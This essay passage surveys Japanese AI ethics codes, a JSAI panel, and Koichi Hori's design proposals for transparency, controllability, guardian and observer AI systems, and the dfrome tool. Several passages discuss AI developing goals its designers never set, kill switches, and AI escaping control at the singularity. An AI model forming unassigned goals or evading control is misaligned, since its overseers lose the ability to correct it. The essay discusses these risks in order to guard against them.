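When Gal asked the panel, in a discussion of weapons, whether engineers should build something just because they could, Satoshi Kurihara, Hiromitsu Hattori and Takeda all said that engineers would. Takeda admitted that nobody knew whether the results would be good, and suggested that researchers might in future have to assess the risks of what they make. Hori wanted to separate the question for individuals from that for the society or the country. He said that he himself would never do research related to the military, though he accepted that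 any technology, even a shogi program, could have military uses. If engineers will build whatever they can, more depends on how the machine behaves, which is a reason both to want something like Article 9 and to distrust it.

Hiroshi Yamakawa, who led a non-profit organisation working on general-purpose AI, gave a technical argument for the article. He said a highly autonomous system can turn means into ends, much as a child comes to value money, and so develop goals its designers never gave it. He recommended kill switches at several levels, ways to detect dangerous goals, and techniques to stop such goals from forming. He thought stopping them from forming led back to Article 9's problem of how to give AI a sense of ethics like a person's. This defence is stronger than Matsuo's because it connects the article to a way systems can go wrong.

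Near the end, Gal asked whether an AI partner would have freedom of expression and freedom to make decisions. Nishida supported freedom of expression, because AI might have better ideas than people, but was unsure who should make the final decision. Members of the public had asked in written comments whether the Guidelines confused present AI with future AI. Matsuo conceded that the Guidelines mixed the two, and said he wanted people to understand the current state of AI first.

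### Other principles of the period

Ema distinguished research ethics from "AI ethics", which covers how to develop AI and how it affects society, and from "ethical AI", meaning AI that itself behaves morally. She classed the Guidelines as mostly research ethics, but Article 9 belongs under ethical AI. In her view, two foreign documents dealt mainly with AI ethics but also touched on ethical AI: the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute released in January 2017, and the IEEE initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design* of December 2016.

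| Text | Whom it addresses | AI's own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Guidelines | JSAI members | AI must be able to comply before it can join society |
| Asilomar AI Principles | Researchers, funders and policymakers | Safety, human control and agreement with human values are aims for the people who build AI |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | Mainly engineers, with policymakers and lawyers | Engineers take ethics into account in the design |
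| Communications ministry's draft, July 2017 | Developers | Developers keep systems controllable and see that they respect human values |
| Cabinet Office principles, 2019 | Society, especially lawmakers and officials; also developers and operators | AI is a tool, and people answer for the results |

The other four texts all leave the duties with people but differ in how they would put those duties into effect. More than 150 people contributed to *Ethically Aligned Design*, according to the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017). One of the two purposes of *Ethically Aligned Design* was to prepare a technical standard, P7000, for dealing with ethical concerns during system design, and six more standards were under discussion. Unlike Article 9, a design standard gives engineers something specific to do.

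The ministry's draft came from the Conference toward AI Network Society, which included several experts from JSAI's committee. They would have known of Article 9, but the Conference did not adopt its central idea that AI itself should follow the principles. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* cites an interview with a drafter, who said that some computer scientists in the group thought people would be unable to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that people must control it. The group settled on abstract, non-binding principles that both sides could accept. The interview does not explain why the Conference left out Article 9's central idea.

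In its 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, the Government of Japan answers Gal's question about how to treat AI by describing it as a "technologically advanced tool". Under the principles, people must decide for themselves how to use AI, and those who develop, supply and use it are responsible for the consequences. This avoids the gap in responsibility that Gal pointed out. It also doesn't account for the case Yamakawa had in mind, a system that pursues goals nobody gave it. Kawashima (2019) supports the human-centred approach on theoretical grounds in *"Human Orientation" in an AI society*, arguing that humans and machines are clearly different.

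The article thus had little visible effect on later Japanese principles. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* calls it unique among the codes that followed, in Japan and elsewhere. Kukita's survey, written eight months after the announcement, lists its heading among the nine without commenting on it there. Interest in the subject continued inside JSAI, where *SIG-AGI 30th Panel Discussion* (Yamakawa, Ichise and colleagues, 2025) discussed the need to study "emergent machine ethics".

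Developers of language models have since begun to train systems on written principles, though nothing suggests that Article 9 influenced them. The American company Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a "constitution" that states how Claude should act and why. This training has the same difficulty as the Japanese text of Article 9, because a model may comply in every case its makers test without being able to comply in new ones.

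## Hori on what AI researchers owe society

Hori was writing about how to build AI responsibly a year before the Ethics Committee published its draft code. *How should we advance the research and development of AI* (Hori, 2015) starts from the technological singularity, the point at which machines' abilities wholly exceed people's. Hori asked how researchers should work and proposed some design principles, without discussing whether the singularity would come. An engineer who thinks it impossible can still accept principles of this kind, since anyone has reason to want a machine that people can understand and stop. When Hori mentioned the familiar demands for transparency, explainability and controllability in 2018, he referred readers to this article.

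### Citizens, governments and guidelines

On 31 October 2016 Hori presented his ideas to the communications ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society. An earlier committee had proposed eight principles for AI research and development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Hori began his slides by questioning whether there was any point in drawing up guidelines now, when large American companies already led in research, development and commercial use. He also asked who was supposed to follow them, when, how, and for what kind of AI.

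In the essay he submitted with the slides, Hori wrote that citizens, not governments, have the right to decide AI ethics and the guidelines for developing AI. He based this on his view that AI should amplify what people do in whatever way they choose. This belief put him in an awkward position on a government panel. He wrote that he could have told its members the panel was meaningless, "but I am not so brave". He decided to give his opinion both as a citizen and as a researcher.

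Debora Spar's book *Ruling the Waves* divides the history of a new technology into invention, commercialisation, a "creative anarchy" of competing firms, and finally rules. Hori had a reason to take part because he thought AI was moving too fast for anyone to wait for the last phase. But he also thought everyone concerned should consent to the rules, including, hypothetically, people not yet born, since technology affects them too. Matsuo later asked only for a majority before JSAI would consider a practical process. Hori described no procedure for reaching full consent, and requiring it would let a company veto a rule meant to restrain it.

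Hori listed 17 common anxieties about AI, from human extinction to how often systems will fail, and discussed them with AI experts, humanities scholars and ordinary citizens. Many people asked first about love between a person and an AI. He found that this always led to the question of what love is, which he didn't think a government should answer. AI researchers had no fixed answer either, but they could give people correct information about what AI can be. Hiroshi Maruyama, another AI researcher, later named three urgent tasks for his colleagues, and the first was also to convey the technology correctly.

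This duty is modest, but it is hard to separate information from opinion. Hori wrote that employers, not AI, take work away, and that the easiest remedy is for workers to use open AI tools and so become better than AI alone. His remedy depends on the forecast that a person with AI will keep outperforming AI alone, and a worker who relied on that forecast could lose a great deal if it proved wrong.

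### Four requirements for design

Hori considered a rule that AI should be honest, but preferred rules about AI's basic structure. If small pieces of machine intelligence are embedded everywhere, honesty depends on how they work together with people, and no single piece can guarantee it. He proposed four requirements.

Transparency means fewer black boxes. A black box makes faults harder to fix and tampering slower to detect. Open-source software is very transparent, but Hori's minimum was that a system's working principles should be known. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a professional Go player, met this minimum. Its code was not public, but researchers knew that it learned from past games and found new tactics by deep learning. Hori thought this was enough for a board game.

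Hori invented a case to explain why publishing source code would not be enough in health care. The toilets in every house are connected to a network and exchange data about their users. One day a toilet announces that its owner will die in a month, a prediction based on the health records of a huge number of people. Publishing all the source code would not help the owner. The toilet has only learned that data like his tend to precede death, so it cannot explain why he will die or how he could avoid it.

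The toilet case shows the need for accountability, by which Hori meant that AI should be able to explain what it says and does. The ministry had used the same word in its earlier proposal for a duty of researchers and developers towards users and others affected. The difference matters to the toilet's owner, who may want an explanation from the machine but can get compensation only from a person or company.

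Hori did not require accountability of every system. When two aircraft are about to collide, nobody has time for an explanation, so it should come from the designers beforehand and from investigators after an accident. He thought it too difficult to separate fields that need accountability from those that do not. His slides called for detailed guidelines suited to each purpose, technology and context of use, which would have been a lot of work for the panel.

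Accountability depends on traceability, the ability to find out afterwards what caused an event. A small sensor may not have enough memory to store its own history. Hori therefore suggested adding separate elements to the network to record what the others do. Engineers could use the records to analyse accidents and to protect the whole system while it runs.

Hori ranked controllability as the most important of the four. As an engineer, he could hardly believe that any engineer would accept an uncontrollable machine. But AI, unlike older machines, can learn and change itself, and connections among many systems may produce results that nobody predicted. In the slides, control includes being able to change the evaluation function, the measure a system uses to judge its own results. Hori raised the objection that the singularity is by definition the point where control fails, and replied that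 people should take whatever steps they can to avoid reaching that point. This is a good reason to try, but it does not show that the steps would work.

The slides also mention reversibility, the ability to undo what has happened. It appears in brackets, with a note that it is hard to decide what should be reversible and how far. The essay leaves it out, which is a pity, because a system that can undo its actions gives people a second chance when control fails.

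### Guardian AI and grass-root technology

Hori doubted that people could directly control every AI system embedded in society. He proposed building "guardian AI" systems to watch the others and adjust the relations between them before harm occurs. Since people disagree about what counts as harm, he thought each person should be able to customise their own guardian AI. He admitted that researchers had not studied such systems much, but he thought they were feasible and compared them to more intelligent anti-virus software.

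The comparison makes guardian AI sound easier than it is. Anti-virus software runs on a computer its owner controls and blocks programs the owner does not want. A guardian would have to influence machines that belong to other people, such as a neighbour's car or an insurer's server, and Hori did not explain what would give it the authority to do so. Two people's guardians might also try to influence the same machine in opposite ways.

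Hori wanted guardians to be "grass-root" technology, meaning open technology that citizens can freely choose and use. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had expected a free market to give AI human values, because each step needs the market's acceptance. Hori agreed with him that secretive government programmes would fail to control AI, but doubted that a market dominated by a few giant firms was working as an open one. He meant grass-root technology to reopen that market. He also thought openness was the best defence against terrorists, because it would let others predict abuse and prepare for it. But attackers get the same tools, so this works only if the defenders are quicker.

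Hori also used the market to explain who would follow guidelines, and why. He argued that people would prefer AI built according to the guidelines, so such AI would survive and its makers would profit from complying. Six weeks later, the ministry's secretariat included using the market to make the principles effective in its list of issues for the guidelines, though this does not show that the idea came from Hori.

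The argument works only if buyers can recognise compliant products and have a real choice of supplier. Hori's own account of AI makes both doubtful, because he expected it to spread through daily life in forms people do not notice, and people cannot reject a system they do not know about.

### Were data and scale the only obstacles?

Hori thought networks of grass-root technology could come to match the giants. He wrote that AI techniques were simpler than people imagined and that university researchers knew almost everything about them. The giants led because they had a monopoly on data and could scale a simple technique up to a huge system. A 2019 article from a Japanese public research centre, published by the patent information organisation Japio, describes data, computing power and the people who develop the algorithms as increasingly concentrated in a few organisations.

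Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that others can download and run it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first shown o1 only months earlier and had not published its method. Open-weight models have since stayed fairly close behind the best closed ones.

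R1 supports the part of Hori's claim about knowledge, because rivals would struggle to come so close if the leading firms depended on techniques that nobody else could work out. It gives less support to his hope for networks of citizens. Meta, which has also released open-weight models, is itself a giant, and training a leading model still takes a company that can pay for computing on a very large scale. Citizens can now use and adapt open-weight models, but they still depend on companies to release them. These models also do not automatically meet Hori's requirements. Anyone can inspect a model's numbers, but this, like reading the toilet's source code, does not show why the model gave a particular answer.

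### Harm when every part follows the rules

By 2018 Hori had come to think that good guidelines would not be enough even if everyone obeyed them. In *人工知能として認識されない人工知能の埋め込まれる社会に向けて* ("Towards a society with embedded AI that people do not recognise as AI"), a paper for the ministry's journal, Hori argued that AI systems that are sound on their own may still cause unexpected harm when they interact, and that society would therefore have to change along with the technology.

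In his main example, a man buys a new refrigerator and agrees to let a service use information about its contents to help manage his health. The refrigerator sends the information to a health company, whose programs work out how he could eat better. The company suspects that he would ignore direct advice, so it makes an arrangement with a food retailer. When he next goes to the supermarket, he sees an advertisement for spinach that is visible only to him. He feels like eating spinach and buys some.

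Suppose the service makes him ill, though everyone involved meant well. The company never told him what to eat, and he chose the spinach himself, but someone designed the advertisement to influence him in particular. It would be hard to prove that the service caused any one person's illness, but its users might fall ill significantly more often than other people. Hori asked who would then be responsible.

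Hori called the example contrived, and it has another weakness. The buyer agreed to a health service, not to hidden persuasion, so a strict transparency rule would already forbid the advertisement. The example would be stronger if the man took warfarin, a blood thinner that the vitamin K in spinach counteracts, and a second system had set his dose to suit his old diet. Both systems would be open about what they do, and each would give advice that is sound on its own, but together they would put him at risk of a blood clot. Hori's general point still holds, even though his own example does not quite establish it.

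### The liquefaction of responsibility

Hori suggested that concepts such as responsibility, tools, the self, free will, explanation and rights may undergo "liquefaction" in a society like this. He meant that their boundaries stop being fixed, they apply to a wider and shifting range of things, and they mix with other liquefied concepts. He took the word from his own work on knowledge and from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's *Liquid Modernity*.

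In Hori's account, responsibility depends on free will. We usually blame a person because she decided to act. If her decision grew out of many small nudges she never noticed, it is less clear that it was wholly hers, and Hori concluded that responsibility might have to be distributed too. He wanted a system in which people, machines and data share responsibility when, for example, a forecast of rain clouds proves wrong. He made the slides *AI 研究者の視点から* ("From an AI researcher's viewpoint") as technical adviser to a ministry subcommittee. In them he also linked the blurred line between people and machines to a blurred line between their responsibilities, and called for a debate from the citizens' point of view.

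Hori wanted such a system partly because he feared that, without it, researchers could not develop AI with peace of mind. Someone who lost money on a forecast might sue the programmer. The worry is reasonable, but it gives AI researchers a stake in how blame is assigned. Machines and data cannot pay compensation or apologise, so any share of the blame assigned to them falls on nobody unless an insurer or a public fund pays. In 2016 Hori had expected insurance to change along with shared responsibility. He also expected premiums to fall because AI would make society safer, but he gave no evidence for this.

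### The artificial leg

In the 2018 paper, Hori was also sceptical about asking AI to explain itself, which seems at odds with the accountability requirement of 2016. He imagined a long jumper with an artificial leg who beats the jumpers without one. Long-time wearers may come to feel such a leg as part of their body, so even the athlete may not know how much of the jump was due to training and how much to the leg. Hori compared demanding an explanation from an AI to ordering the leg to describe its own contribution. Finding out would require measuring from outside, with sensors on the athlete and the leg.

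This argument concerns only how to divide credit or blame between a person and a machine that act together. A footnote in the paper confirms that Hori meant explaining what people do with AI, not how the AI works. The owner of the toilet, however, wants to know what in his data led to the prediction, and the example of the leg gives no reason to think a better machine couldn't tell him. Outside measurement would still be useful for checking whether the machine's explanation was true.

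### Who watches the observers?

Hori's solution was to build separate observing systems that would look for early signs of harm, issue warnings, and help work out who or what had contributed to an outcome. These systems would have to use AI themselves, and engineers would have to deploy them throughout society, as with the systems they observe.

Hori saw two problems with having some systems observe others. Each observing system might need another to observe it, and so on without end. Badly designed observers could also help those in power monitor the population. He proposed putting all the systems on the same level, where they would act on and observe one another, and designing them so that the whole always returns to a state that is good for people. He conceded that nobody could really design the whole, but he thought it practical to release many different grassroots AI networks into society,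 where they might work as human communities do.

This avoids an endless series of observers, but it conflicts with the paper's premise. If systems that work well individually can cause harm by interacting in unexpected ways, adding more of them creates more chances for harm. Hori gave no mechanism for returning the whole to a good state. Human communities offer little reassurance either, since they also quarrel and panic.

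The risk of surveillance is hard to remove as well. A guardian that works only for the man with the refrigerator might notice the advertisement that only he can see. It could not discover that the service's users fall ill more often, because that requires comparing the health and habits of many people. Grass-root networks might share this information without giving it all to the state, but the networks would then hold it, and someone would have to watch them. Hori acknowledged that he had no concrete design for either the institutions or the AI systems.

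### The G7 paper on accountability

Later that year, Hori and five co-authors from Canada and Japan wrote about institutions in *Accountability in AI* (Millar, Barron and colleagues, 2018), a discussion paper the Canadian government requested for a G7 conference in Montreal on 6 December. Because it is a joint paper, it is weaker evidence of his personal views than his own essays are.

The co-authors distinguished three meanings of accountability. The first is a feature of the AI system, which engineers improve by making the system able to explain itself. The second is deciding which people or groups must answer for the system's effects. The third and broadest is a feature of the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology that develops, buys and uses AI. Hori's 2016 requirement covers the system's ability to explain itself, while his 2018 paper is mainly about the wider arrangement.

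Millar and colleagues wanted accountability to help people trust an AI system as much as it deserves, not simply to increase trust. People who trust a good system too little lose its benefits, and those who trust a system too much may be hurt, like drivers who overestimated what an automated car could do. The co-authors also thought transparency was not enough without procedures for acting on what it reveals. For instance, a routine update to a traffic program could shift risk among millions of road users, and existing law might not settle who should decide on that shift or answer for the results.

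They ended with seven questions for the conference, which they left unanswered, including which systems need stricter rules and whether regulation or softer methods suit each use. Members of the public had commented on an early draft, and one comment in the summary bears directly on Hori's market argument: the free market may eventually produce accountable AI, but people could suffer serious harm in the meantime, which is a case for government involvement. Another comment was that codes of conduct will not be enough to prevent abuse without law. The co-authors printed these as the views of the people they had consulted, alongside a comment that principles for AI should stay non-regulatory to avoid hampering innovation.

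### A tool for ethical design

Hori also returned to creativity support. With Kaira Sekiguchi, a colleague at the University of Tokyo, he built dfrome, a web tool that helps engineers connect a technical design to its effects on society. They thought engineers ignored AI ethics partly because there was too much of it and it was too abstract. The University of Tokyo's notice of Hori's retirement lists only two works, one of which is his 2020 paper with Sekiguchi on dfrome.

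An engineer using dfrome describes a design as a chain of changes, each causing a change at a higher level. The levels run from materials and parts, through the system and its use, up to the "ethics level", which covers social values such as freedom. The designer's personal reasons for a choice, and how that choice affects the designer, go on a separate axis.

A self-checkout system for a shop, for example, replaces cashiers, who lose their jobs and their economic power. At the top of the chain, society has less freedom and equality. The engineer then looks for another design, such as a system for bakeries that recognises the bread on a tray and shows the cashier a list of candidates when the match is uncertain. The cashier keeps the job and has more time for customers. This design fits Hori's old preference for amplifiers over substitutes, though a baker might still use the time saved to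 employ fewer cashiers.

The tool stores each chain, or tree of chains, in a shared database along with others taken from ethical guidelines and technical papers. It converts the text into lists of numbers and calculates how similar two trees are. An engineer can ask for similar trees to find related ideas, or for dissimilar ones to find a point of view they have missed. It can also recommend a path from a technical change to a social consequence.

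Sekiguchi and Hori first tested dfrome in a demonstration with 59 trees. They entered a method for comparing texts, and the tool returned paths that led to human rights and to the invasion of privacy. The nearest trees were mostly sensible, but the most distant ones showed no clear pattern. One recommendation linked setting social norms to a mathematical technique for studying fluid flow. Sekiguchi and Hori treated this as a novel idea, but it could as easily be an accident of the calculation, since nobody tried to put it into practice.

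Sekiguchi and Hori also discussed delivery drones with an expert on AI and its ethics and an expert on public law. The group thought that a drone made only from openly available technology would give an opponent no technical advantage, and so might be less of a military risk. When Sekiguchi and Hori entered a description of small drones, a path to military use ranked sixth among the recommendations. It fell to sixteenth after they added that the drones were based on transparent technologies. The ranking fell because the new words changed the similarity scores, which isn't evidence that such drones are less likely to be used in war.

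A fairer test needs people who did not build the tool. *Can ethics enhance creative design activity* (2019) describes user experiments with students doing AI research, and concludes that ethical thinking can help designers produce new and practical ideas. Students are reasonable first subjects, but company engineers have deadlines and managers, and lack of time was one of the obstacles dfrome was supposed to overcome.

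*Grass-roots AI Network for Supporting Ethical Design Practice*, by Sekiguchi and Hori, connected this work with Hori's older hope for grass-root technology. Sekiguchi and colleagues have since introduced the method and a support tool into industry and education, according to the University of Tokyo's *AI ELSI Award (Special Category) from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The award came from Hori's former committee, JSAI's Ethics Committee.
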